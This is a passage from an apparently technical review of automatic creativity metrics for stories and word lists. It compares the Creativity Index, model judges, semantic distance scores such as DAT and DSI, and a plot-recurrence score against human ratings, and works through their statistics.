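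The human passages are an unusually demanding comparison because they are all literary fiction from one magazine, whose editors have probably cut many novel phrases that didn't work. This could be why novel phrases fit no worse than familiar ones in the human text. Unedited drafts might show the same decline in fit as the OLMo passages, and writers in other genres, such as thrillers or comic verse, might tolerate more or less strangeness.

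Cutting passages at punctuation also creates odd units. One human-written phrase that a writer rejected ends mid-sentence: "the child who was at once a present fundamental fact but". The writer disliked it in context too, but its author never meant it to stand alone. This design also gives no separate score to a plot twist or to a comparison that builds over several sentences.

### Predicting which imitation experts prefer

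Saakyan and colleagues also tested the Creativity Index itself, using whole passages. They collected 150 pairs of short texts that imitate famous authors, with one text in each pair by a trained writer and the other by a language model. Three expert writers each chose between the texts in every pair, which gave 450 preferences.

The pairs appear to come from an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Three models from 2024 and writers from leading US creative writing programmes received the same instructions for imitating 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. The instructions contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and details of what the new text should cover. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions.

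The Creativity Index predicted which text the experts preferred. The odds that an expert preferred a text rose by a factor of 1.66 for each standard deviation by which it outscored the other. The index did better here than in the work of Tutone and colleagues, where its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was near zero. This result is consistent with the 91% because a passage contains dozens of phrases, so its overall score can be informative even when most of its novel phrases are unremarkable.

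A simpler explanation would be that experts prefer human writing, which also scores higher on the index. The equation probably adjusts for this. Its large constant term favours the first text in each pair, which suggests that the human text always came first and that the constant accounts for the general preference for it. If so, the 1.66 means that experts favoured the human text more strongly when it outscored the other text by more.

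The researchers compared the index with a model judge. They gave GPT-5 some examples of phrases that the expert writers had found novel, asked it to list the novel phrases in each imitation, and divided the number of phrases listed by the text's length. A lead of one standard deviation on this measure multiplied the odds of being preferred by 1.88.

The difference between 1.88 and 1.66 is too small to settle which measure is better. The ranges of plausible values for the two effects overlap almost completely. When the researchers put both measures into one equation, neither had an effect that they could clearly distinguish from zero, probably because the measures share much of their information. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.010 for the judge's count in this equation, but the reported range includes zero, so 0.10 is more likely.)

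Adding the judge's count to an equation that already included the Creativity Index improved the fit slightly (p = 0.096, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Adding the index to an equation that already included the judge's count improved the fit even less (p = 0.35). These results weakly favor the judge, but 450 preferences are too few to show that it is better. The judge also had an advantage because its examples came from expert writers, while the index uses no information about what experts like.

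Both measures may behave differently when the machine text is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues later trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. By their estimate, expert readers preferred the resulting machine version for its writing quality 58% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues tested the Creativity Index only on pairs in which the model worked from instructions and samples.

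## Readers' ratings of whole stories against automatic scores

The experts who tended to prefer texts with a higher Creativity Index were comparing two imitations of the same author, whereas ordinary readers usually read one story at a time. Tutone and colleagues asked 115 volunteers to rate whole stories one at a time and found that the rankings from seven automatic scores hardly matched the volunteers' rankings.

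### The stories and the volunteers

Half of the 200 stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on premises that others post. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 wrote 20 stories each, using different premises from the forum. The models were instructed to write between 200 and 500 words and to vary the length. The human writers were forum users rather than the published novelists of the original Creativity Index study, so human and machine prose probably differed less than in that study.

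The volunteers ranged from professors to people with no connection to a university, and they didn't know which stories came from a machine. They rated each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions: authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. They submitted 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The paper gives no figure for how well they agreed.

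Translation also complicates the comparison, because the Creativity Index depends on the exact words of the English text, and volunteers may have rated an Italian version. Every story was available in both languages, and about 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers. The models translated their own stories and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading Gemini's wording. A translation can lose an inventive phrase or tidy up a clumsy one.

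### Scores for repetition within a story

Three of the seven scores are the Creativity Index, perplexity and the average distance between a story's sentences. The other four measure how much a story repeats its words or its grammar.

The simplest measure of vocabulary divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. It penalizes long texts, because words such as "the" keep coming back. A length-adjusted version, called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, divides by the number of different words that random draws from a vocabulary would produce. For a text of C words, D of them different, and a vocabulary of V words,

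score = D / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C] ).

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, 400 random draws would produce about 397 different words. A 400-word story with 200 different words therefore scores 200/397, or 0.50, the same as on the unadjusted measure, so the adjustment has almost no effect at this length. Real writers repeat "the" and "she" far more often than random draws would, so longer stories probably still get lower scores.

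For the three grammatical scores, a program labels every word in a story with its part of speech and then measures repetition only in the sequence of labels. "The old sailor opened the rusty gate" and "A tired nurse locked the empty ward" have the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun.

The compression ratio is the size of this sequence divided by its size after standard file compression. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so they get a higher ratio. The template rate is the share of words that belong to at least one of the story's common patterns, or templates. Templates per token counts a word once for each template it belongs to, then divides the total by the number of words. Suppose two four-word templates match words 1–4 and words 3–6 of a ten-word passage. Six of the ten words belong to a template, so the template rate is 0.6. Words 3 and 4 belong to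 both templates and count twice, so templates per token is 8/10, or 0.8. On all three scores, a higher value means more repetitive grammar.

### Correlations close to zero

Most of the 77 rank correlations between the seven automatic scores and the eleven rated dimensions fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and at no more than 0.11 with any other dimension. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration, so readers slightly favoured the more predictable stories.

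The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between the compression ratio and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues suggest that descriptive writing often uses parallel sentences, which readers may experience as rich detail. Length could also explain the correlation, since longer sequences usually compress better and longer stories have more room for detail.

Analysing human and machine stories separately didn't reveal a score that matched readers' ratings better. Among machine stories, only the distance between sentences had correlations with ratings stronger than 0.2 in either direction. Stories whose sentences were less related got lower marks for authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency. Among human stories, a higher compression ratio went with higher marks on every dimension, but a higher template rate went with slightly lower marks for originality, novelty and creativity,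 even though both scores measure repetitive grammar.

The volunteers seem to have understood creativity roughly in line with the standard definition. Their ratings for overall creativity were most closely related to their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. This is only modest evidence, because someone who likes a story may rate it higher on everything.

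### A model judge that preferred machine stories

The researchers also tried a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a judge. They asked about each dimension in a separate conversation, so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence the mark for originality. These are the average marks on six of the eleven dimensions:

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
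|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers gave machine stories significantly higher marks than human stories only for elaboration and authenticity, while the judge gave them higher marks on all eleven dimensions. The judge gave every machine story full marks for creativity, so its marks can't show which one is the most creative. Its marks for human stories varied, but they correlated only weakly with the readers' marks. Kendall's rank correlation, which usually gives lower values than Spearman's, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

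Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so the judge favoured machine prose in general. Some of the gap may exist because the machine stories really were more polished. If the judge was given the human stories in their original English, its copies contained any errors that Gemini's translation removed for the Italian readers.

Other judges have shown different biases. When Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score film plots, it gave human-written ones an average of 2.69 out of 5 and machine-written ones 2.02. But it was so strict that only 3 of the 150 human plots scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, which was the threshold for counting a plot as creative. In a separate test on practical problems, they changed the question from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional", and about 20%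 of the verdicts contradicted each other.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* reports a more favourable result. Its model judge agreed with human labels 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because combining several people's labels removes some individual quirks. Still, a judge that fails on one task may be usable on another, so researchers have to check it against people each time.

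### How much could disagreement between readers hide?

With only about two readers per story, one generous or bored reader can change a story's average considerably. This kind of noise lowers every correlation with the ratings, so even an excellent score might look useless. Psychologists have a standard formula for the effect, which they call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score).

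Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that is not random error. An automatic score that gives the same result every time has a reliability of 1. The volunteers' reliability is unknown. For comparison, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, collected three ratings for each of 1,056 stories written to prompts from the same forum. The reliability of the three-person averages ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, with a mean of about 0.40.

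If the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, a perfect measure of creativity would correlate with them at √0.4, or about 0.63. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.07 by 0.63 gives a corrected correlation of 0.11. The volunteers supplied 2.2 ratings per story instead of three, which would lower the reliability to about 0.33 and the maximum correlation to 0.57, but the corrected correlation would still be only 0.12. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.07 only if the reliability were about 0.02, which would make the ratings almost pure noise.

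Chance in which stories were chosen creates more uncertainty. With 200 stories, the plausible range around the correlation of 0.07 is about −0.07 to 0.21. Dividing both ends by 0.63 widens it to −0.11 to 0.33. The study therefore rules out a strong relationship between the Creativity Index and these readers' idea of creativity, but not a moderate one.

The formula also corrects only for random error. Suppose half the readers enjoy strange wording and the other half dislike it. An index of strange wording could then predict each group's ratings well and still have no correlation with the average rating.

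Other automatic scores have matched readers' ratings better, even when the ratings were noisy. Chhun and colleagues compared 72 automatic metrics with readers' ratings. A simple statistic called Novelty-1 had a correlation of 0.33 in absolute value with surprise, the least reliably rated dimension. A measure of how many short runs of letters a story shared with a human story on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.59 with complexity. The machine stories came from ten systems, all from 2021 or earlier and some much weaker than others, which probably made the stories easier to rank than those of five leading models.

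The same metrics ranked the ten systems better than they ranked individual stories. Averaging a system's scores over 96 stories cancels much of the error in both the ratings and the metric. A metric can therefore help compare two models even if its score for a single story is almost uninformative.

### Persian texts and scores built to match the ratings

Ratings as noisy as these can also agree with automatic scores when researchers design the scores to match the questions they ask raters. The Persian framework *CLIN* has separate scores for originality, fluency and elaboration, the three dimensions that its raters judged. It tests these scores on 200 short literary texts, many only one sentence long, about hope, despair, longing, love or friendship. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five native speakers rated each text from 1 to 3.

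The originality score is the product of the framework's measures of global and local originality. Global originality is the text's perplexity, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and anything from 1,000 upwards becomes 1. Local originality is the distance between the text's embedding and the average embedding for its topic. A love poem with a perplexity of 31 and a distance of 0.4 would score 0.03 × 0.4, or 0.012.

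To score fluency, here meaning the number of ideas in a text, a program groups words with similar embeddings and counts the groups. The elaboration score is the number of different words, leaving out very common ones such as "the".

| Dimension | Correlation with ratings | Reliability of ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.45 | 0.395 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.46 | 0.491 | 0.66 |
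| Elaboration | 0.67 | 0.557 | 0.90 |

The last column applies the attenuation formula to the published figures. The originality ratings were about as unreliable as those for the Reddit-prompt stories, yet the correlation was 0.45. This is further evidence that noisy ratings alone don't explain the Creativity Index's correlation of 0.07.

The rating instructions explain much of the close match. Raters were told to judge originality by clichés and unexpected combinations of words, which is close to what perplexity detects. They were also told to give the top mark for fluency to a sentence with three or more clauses. Longer texts tend to have more clauses, more groups of words and more different words, so length may explain part of the 0.46 and the 0.67. If a count of all the words matched the elaboration ratings equally well, the count of different words would be a much less impressive measure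 of elaboration.

None of the three scores is meant to measure overall creativity. Raters' creativity ratings correlated at 0.58 with their originality ratings but at only 0.25 with their elaboration ratings, the dimension that *CLIN* predicts best. Readers can also judge the wording of a single sentence more easily than the wording of a story, where they must also follow the plot and characters.

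### Plots, practical problems and research papers

Lu and colleagues tested the Creativity Index without ratings. In each of three domains, they compared the average scores of texts they labelled creative and texts they labelled uncreative. For film plots, the index averaged 0.72 for the creative set and 0.53 for the uncreative one. Scores within each set varied so little that, if they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen creative plot would score higher than a randomly chosen uncreative one about 99% of the time.

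This result is less impressive than it looks because the "creative" plots are just the human-written ones and the "uncreative" plots the machine-written ones. To check these labels, the researchers had annotators compare 100 pairs of one human plot and one machine plot, and the annotators found the human plot more creative in 88. The labels are therefore a fair guide to which plot in such a pair people find more creative, but they can't show whether the index would correctly rank two human plots or two machine plots.

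The other two domains didn't rely on authorship in this way. One contained conventional solutions to practical problems and 573 unconventional ones, such as using a household object for something it wasn't designed to do. The index averaged 0.76 for the unconventional solutions and 0.75 for the conventional ones. The other contained introductions to 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a machine-learning conference, matched on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation. The index averaged 0.71 for both sets.

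These failures show that the index doesn't detect original ideas, but they are a harsh test of a measure of wording. The researchers had rephrased all the solutions in a consistent style, which would remove much of the difference in wording that the index could detect. Reviewers can also reject a creative paper for many reasons, even after some matching.

A small experiment separates wording from ideas more directly. The researchers scored summaries of the same films from Wikipedia and two spoiler websites. The averages were 0.72, 0.66 and 0.65. Retelling the same plot in different words therefore changed the index by up to 0.07, more than a third of the gap between human and machine plots.

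The grammatical scores also separated human from machine plots. About 97% of the machine plots contained at least one of the common patterns, compared with 77% of the human ones. Machine plots often introduced a twist with a sentence such as "her life takes a turn when she meets…". These scores gave no consistent result in the other two domains. Perplexity failed even on the plots, where it was slightly higher for machine texts. Another score, which measured the distance in meaning between five main concepts that a model extracted from each text, did not help either.

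### Why experts' choices and readers' marks differ

A score can separate human from machine texts very well and still be useless for predicting ratings. The large gap between human and machine plots helps the index predict people's preferences when they favor the human text, as they did in 88 of 100 pairs. The gap doesn't help when readers rate the two groups about equally, as the volunteers did. The index would then have to predict which stories readers find more creative within each group.

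This explains the result for film plots better than it explains the experts' choices between imitations, since the analysis by Saakyan and colleagues probably already adjusts for a general preference for human texts. But the experts compared two texts on the same subject, so differences in phrasing stood out, while the volunteers rated stories with many different premises. A reader might rate a story with ordinary sentences highly because of its premise, which came from another forum user.

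Experts may also care more about the qualities that go with unusual phrasing. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compares ratings of the same very short stories by two psychology students with creative-writing experience and by 96 non-experts. The non-experts and three model judges rated machine stories as more creative than human ones. The two students mostly agreed with automatic scores that favoured the human stories, including measures of semantic distance. Non-experts' ratings depended more on features such as word count, and experts' ratings more on the complexity of the meaning.

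The three model judges agreed with each other much more closely than the non-experts did, with reliability between 0.86 and 0.94 compared with 0.43 to 0.71. Models can therefore be consistent with one another and still disagree with experts.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar division among 101 readers in five earlier datasets. They computed 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone, and trained a separate program for each reader to predict that reader's preferences. They then sorted the readers into two groups by the features that mattered most to the predictions. Vocabulary, sentence structure and readability mattered most in the group that included most lay readers, while variety of themes, rhythm and rhetoric mattered more in the group that included most critics and professional writers.

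However, the two kinds of reader had mostly read different stories, so the grouping may partly reflect differences between the stories. Predictability, the feature closest to perplexity, mattered about equally to both groups, which is evidence against the simple explanation that only experts notice unusual wording.

Lay readers mean different things by creativity. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) left the word undefined and asked 68 readers afterwards what had influenced their scores. Twenty-one mentioned writing style, including vocabulary and fluency, and another 21 mentioned how familiar or predictable the plot was. An n-gram score can't detect a familiar plot, and it may penalize the fluent style that some of the other readers rewarded.

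The two results may also differ less than they seem. If each expert's choice reflects an underlying preference plus random noise, the odds ratio of 1.66 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.48. The volunteers' correlation of 0.07 has a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.21, so the same weak relationship could have produced both results.

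## Semantic distance scores from the psychology of creativity

None of the seven automatic scores that Tutone and colleagues tested had a correlation above 0.29 with readers' ratings. Psychologists developed a different kind of score to replace the people who mark creativity tests. It measures how far apart ideas are in meaning, and psychologists have reported correlations above 0.7 for it.

The theory behind semantic distance scores dates from 1962, when Mednick proposed that creative people connect remote ideas more easily than others do. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, illustrate it with the word "table", which a less creative person links strongly to "chair" and only weakly to "splendid", while a more creative person links it to both about equally. If Mednick was right, the distance between a person's ideas should give some indication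 of how creative that person is.

### Naming unrelated words

Olson and colleagues introduced the Divergent Association Task (DAT) in 2021. It asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, which takes about two minutes. The rules exclude proper nouns and technical terms. A program keeps the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, and compares their embeddings:

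DAT score = 100 × average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words.

For example, the four words "whale", "teaspoon", "verdict" and "moss" make six pairs. The distances might be 0.85 for whale–teaspoon, 0.90 for whale–verdict, 0.65 for whale–moss, 0.95 for teaspoon–verdict, 0.80 for teaspoon–moss and 0.95 for verdict–moss. They average 0.85, so the score is 85. Replacing "verdict" with "dolphin", at distances of 0.20 from "whale", 0.85 from "teaspoon" and 0.70 from "moss", would lower the score to 67.5.

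Human averages are fairly stable. The participants in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* averaged 76.95, with a standard deviation of 6.13. The 291 story writers who completed the test for *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* averaged 77.24. But scores are comparable only if they use the same embeddings. The standard embeddings are GloVe, but *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* used Word2vec.

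*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) reports that people's DAT scores correlate with their results on the alternate uses task and are similar when they retake the DAT. This is evidence that the DAT measures something about a person, but not evidence about texts, since a list of nouns has no plot, style or context.

### Unusual uses and word associations

Beaty and Johnson scored answers to the alternate uses task by their distance from the object in the question:

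semantic distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the object and the answer.

To get a single embedding for an answer of several words, the program can add the words' embeddings or multiply them number by number. With toy embeddings of (1, 2) and (3, 1), adding gives (4, 3) and multiplying gives (3, 2). If the object's embedding is (3, 4), the cosine distances from it are 0.04 for the sum and 0.06 for the product.

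Switching from addition to multiplication reversed the result. In the first study, 171 adults listed uses for a box and a rope, and four raters scored the answers for creativity. The correlation between distance and the ratings was −0.37 with addition and 0.91 with multiplication. Answer length largely explains the reversal. The raters scored longer answers higher, while addition gave those answers lower distances and multiplication gave them higher ones. Multiplying by the positive and negative numbers in each extra word's embedding probably moves the result away from the object's embedding, whatever the word means.

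Some of the multiplied score's agreement with the raters therefore comes from length. The score correlated with word count at 0.47, and the ratings correlated with it at 0.41. If length were the only thing the score and the ratings had in common, they would correlate at about 0.47 × 0.41, or 0.19.

The figure of 0.91 also describes an ideal case, because it estimates the relationship between what the four raters had in common and what five sets of embeddings had in common, after a statistical model has removed the noise in each. For the same object, correlations between one rater and one set of embeddings ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. The noise-free estimate was 0.75 in a second sample of 142 people and 0.45 in a third of 133 people, who listed uses for a brick. Beaty and Johnson attribute the lower figure to using only one object.

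Single-word answers remove the problem of length. In another study, people saw a noun and gave a verb that they could creatively connect with it. Raters marked the verbs separately for novelty, appropriateness and creativity. These are the correlations between distance and each rating:

| Rating | First sample (62 people) | Second sample (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Creativity | 0.49 | 0.73 |
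| Appropriateness | −0.81 | −0.93 |

Each person's score was an average over 20 answers in the first sample and 60 in the second, which cancels much of the noise. Even so, 0.95 is close to perfect agreement and is the best evidence that a computed distance can match what people perceive as novel. Distance matched creativity less well because a verb far from its noun looks new but is also less likely to make sense (last row). Beaty and Johnson warn that people could "hack" the score on the alternate uses task by answering with random words.

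Beaty and Johnson's raters were told to give priority to novelty and remoteness for the box, rope and brick, which probably raised the correlations.

### Distance between the words of a story

Johnson and colleagues extended the idea to stories with a measure called divergent semantic integration (DSI):

DSI = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words in the story.

(The paper's printed equation divides by the number of words, but its text divides by the number of pairs, which fits the published scores of about 0.8.)

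Suppose a story about sending a letter contains only three words that count, "letter", "stamp" and "grandmother", and the distances between pairs of them are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Its DSI is the mean of these distances, 0.5. A story with "letter", "alien" and "war", at distances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, scores 0.7.

The embeddings come from BERT, an early Google language model in which a word's embedding depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different embeddings in "river bank" and "robbing a bank". In the first study, DSI correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.54 for the average of five older sets of embeddings that don't depend on context.

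BERT computes 24 embeddings for each word, one per layer. Johnson and colleagues used the sixth and seventh layers, partly because these agreed best with human ratings. If they chose the layers using the same stories they reported results on, the 0.77 is somewhat too high. Later samples with the same prompt, a story containing "stamp", "letter" and "send", gave 0.61, 0.66 and 0.52.

Altogether the researchers tested more than 3,500 short texts:

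| Task | Writers | Average length in words | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a story, ten prompts | 86 | 42 | 0.36 to 0.59 |
| Story linking three photographs, four sets | 125 | 58 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Story with "stamp", "letter" and "send" | 179 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Story with three given words, seven sets | 153 | 70 | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| "Stamp" story, native and second-language speakers of English | 107 and 119 | 86 | 0.66 and 0.52 |
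| Story titled "Frame" or "Glow" | 147 and 141 | 157 | 0.49 and 0.52 |
| Story titled "2305" or "Execution" | 202 | 194 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Story about a superpower, first sample | 133 | 443 | 0.35 |
| Story about a superpower, second sample | 128 | 476 | 0.09 |

These results are much better than the Creativity Index's results with the volunteers, and they held for different kinds of raters. For the stories titled "2305" or "Execution", the correlation was 0.43 with ten experts and 0.46 with 108 novices. Combining all seven sets of given words and removing noise as in the study of boxes and ropes gave an estimated correlation of 0.85.

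DSI also came close to the performance of a single human rater. In the first study, one rater's marks correlated at 0.84 on average with the mean of all five raters, though the paper's summary table gives 0.89. The comparison favours the human rater because the mean includes that rater's own marks.

However, simpler features explained most of the same variation in the first study's ratings as DSI. Word count and five measures of vocabulary and readability together accounted for 53% of the variation, and DSI alone accounted for about 59%. Combining them raised the total to only 66%. With all the measures in one equation, DSI still had about twice the effect of word count.

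To test whether length directly changes DSI, they cut the same stories into samples of different sizes and compared the scores. DSI rose with sample size up to 30 words for the 90-word stories and 50 words for the 200-word stories, then levelled off. This suggests that length has little effect on the scores of longer stories. But the stories in the first study ranged from 16 to 104 words, and if their lengths follow a bell curve, nearly a third had fewer than 50. Some of the shortest may have scored low merely because they were short.

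The levelling off means that an artefact of length can't easily explain the weak correlations for the superpower stories. Johnson and colleagues suggest that longer stories give writers room for character, voice and world-building, so the distance between ideas matters less to raters. The rating question may be just as important, since raters of the superpower stories judged how original the plot was, while most of the other raters judged creativity in general. A story's words can be varied or closely related whether or not its plot is original. DSI also did no better on the outlines, the shortest texts in the table, than on stories of 150 to 200 words, so length alone doesn't determine how well it works.

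### Language models compared with people

The best-known comparison is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026), which used DAT results from 100,000 people. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* calls it the largest to date. GPT-4 and a small Llama model scored above the human average, but the most creative half of the people outscored every model, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds*.

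These two results are compatible if "the most creative half" refers to that group's average. The mean score is 76.95 and the standard deviation is 6.13, so if scores follow a bell curve, the top half of people average about 81.8 and the top tenth about 87.7. A model that scored 80 would beat about 69% of people but score below the top half's average.

The researchers also set tasks in writing haiku, synopses and flash fiction, where human texts kept an advantage, according to The Debrief's *AI can match average human creativity*. A high score for a list of nouns therefore didn't carry over into an advantage in writing, though predicting writing ability is the reason to give a writer the test.

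*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports results for 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Each model answered the DAT 700 times, to match the size of the human sample. Making models larger improved their scores by less and less.

Asking a model 700 times shows how much that model varies, but it does not replace testing 700 people. Any claim about what makes some models more creative than others rests on 35 cases. The DAT also measures only the variety within a list and does not detect repetition between lists, whether they come from one model or several. A model that gave the same excellent list 700 times could therefore get a higher average than one that gave 700 different, slightly weaker lists.

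### Random words and a familiar test

The DAT is difficult for people because memory works by association. Anyone who has just written "whale" is likely to think of "dolphin" or "sea", and has to find an unrelated word instead. A computer can avoid this problem by picking words at random. Nakajima and colleagues drew 500 lists of ten random nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and scored them the same way as language models' lists. No family of models scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. Chen and Ding also found in 2023 that random words from WordNet generally outscored GPT-4.

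The random lists had an unfair advantage because WordNet contains many obscure nouns, while the test's instructions exclude specialized vocabulary. GloVe embeddings can place rare words too far from everything else, so Nakajima and colleagues used SBERT embeddings, which are less sensitive to word frequency. The GloVe and SBERT scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. Using SBERT reduces the advantage but may not remove it. A fairer comparison would draw random words only from everyday vocabulary.

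Nakajima and colleagues also asked the same models to enter ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining how the score works. Most model families scored higher than with the ordinary instructions, which already ask for words that are as different as possible. The models had probably learned about the test, and perhaps about high-scoring answers, from their training text, which is preparation that few human test-takers have had.

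To penalize irrelevant words, Nakajima and colleagues created a conditional version of the test, which adds a cue. The ten words must differ from each other but also relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. Novelty is the DAT score as before, while appropriateness is

100 × average of (1 + cosine similarity of the cue and each word).

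A model's novelty score counts only if its words score significantly higher on appropriateness than random words do. All the models passed. Smaller models generally had the highest novelty, and larger ones chose words that were more closely related to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that size and further training make models more cautious, but they didn't test this explanation.

The ranking depends heavily on the test's low threshold for appropriateness. With about 500 lists on each side, a model would pass if its appropriateness exceeded that of random words by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Beyond that point, greater relevance to the cue adds nothing to the score and usually reduces novelty. Part of this reduction is geometric, because the average distance between seven words can reach about 117 with no cue, but only 87.5 if each word has a cosine similarity of 0.5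 to the cue. A larger model could therefore score lower simply because it followed the cue more closely.

### From differences between people to differences between models

The DAT may predict creativity among people because a varied list and an original idea both require them to escape obvious associations. The correlation needn't hold for a system that produces the list in some other way. Nakajima and colleagues cite evidence that abilities may not go together in language models as they do in people. Before using the DAT to rank models by creativity, researchers would therefore need to check whether models with higher scores also write stories that readers find more original.

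DSI is easier to apply to models than the DAT, because it scores the story itself. But its scores vary very little. The native and second-language speakers averaged 0.799 and 0.803, with standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.013, so a shift of 0.01 is large. BERT's embeddings also depend on punctuation and sentence structure, and a chatbot's habits in either could shift all its scores by that much. Such habits mostly add noise when comparing people, because they vary from writer to writer, but when comparing people with a model, they could be mistaken for a difference in creativity.

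In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, semantic distance scores and non-expert readers' judgments differed on whether people or machines wrote the more creative stories. A measure that ranks students' stories correctly may therefore still mislead when used to compare people with models.

The distance between sentences also did not match the ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected, but they compared sentences instead of words, most of their stories were longer, the premises varied, and each story had few ratings. Johnson and colleagues got their highest correlation with stories of about 60 words, all written to the same prompt and marked by five trained raters.

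## Measuring how often a plot recurs

A semantic distance score such as DSI is computed from the words of one story, so it can't show that a hundred other stories have the same plot. In Franz Kafka's *Give It Up*, a man who is lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 endings for the story. In every one, the policeman either gave directions or walked the man to the station. The endings mention different streets and landmarks and don't copy Kafka, so they could score high on a measure of new phrases even though their plots are practically the same.

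### From continuations to a score

Xu and colleagues' Sui Generis score estimates how unlikely a plot element is to appear in other versions of the story that a model might write.

A program first cuts the story into segments of equal length. A language model then reads the first segment and continues the story 20 times, reads the first two segments and continues it another 20 times, and so on. For each segment i and each earlier stopping point j, the echo rate is the share of continuations that contain something similar to the segment's plot:

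p(i, j) = (continuations from point j that echo segment i) / (all continuations from point j).

The score is a weighted average of the negative logarithms of these rates:

SG(i) = −[0.9 ln p(i, 1) + 0.9² ln p(i, 2) + … + 0.9^(i−1) ln p(i, i−1)] / [0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(i−1)].

Suppose a story has four segments. A woman inherits her aunt's piano, notices that one key makes no sound, takes off the front panel, and finds a bundle of letters behind it. To score the last segment, a model writes ten continuations from each of the three earlier points.

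| The model has read up to | Continuations with hidden letters | −ln p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inheritance | 1 of 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| The silent key | 2 of 10 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| The front panel | 5 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The weighted average is 1.59. If the order of the three echo rates were reversed, the score would be 1.48. Early echoes lower the score more because a plot element is more predictable if a model can produce it from the opening alone.

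An element with no echoes needs a special rule, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. The published scores are consistent with a minimum rate of one in a million. Under that rule, a segment that never recurs scores 13.82, while one with a single echo in 20 at every point scores 3.00. Removing the single early echo from the piano example would raise its score from 1.59 to 5.84. The difference between no echoes and one matters far more than the difference between one and 20, so a story's average depends mostly on how often its plot elements have no echoes. Twenty continuations can't show that an element is as rare as one in a million. An element that a model uses 10% of the time would be absent from all 20 about 12% of the time.

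The method takes a lot of computing. A story of 13 segments requires 240 continuations and 1,560 decisions about whether a continuation repeats a segment's plot.

### Deciding whether two plots match

GPT-4 reads the opening, a continuation and a segment, and decides whether the continuation contains a similar piece of plot, ignoring details such as names, objects and dates. In one example, the segment describes aliens who have grown long and slender because their planet has weak gravity. The continuation mentions slender alien fingers and weak gravity on the aliens' ship. GPT-4 counted this as a match, though a stricter reader might not have.

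To check this step, Xu and colleagues had four people answer the same kind of question with "yes", "no" or "partially", and averaged their answers. GPT-4's decisions had an area under the curve of 92%. This figure is the probability that a method ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Four standard measures of text diversity, including the compression ratio, scored 56% to 70%, because they mostly detect shared wording.

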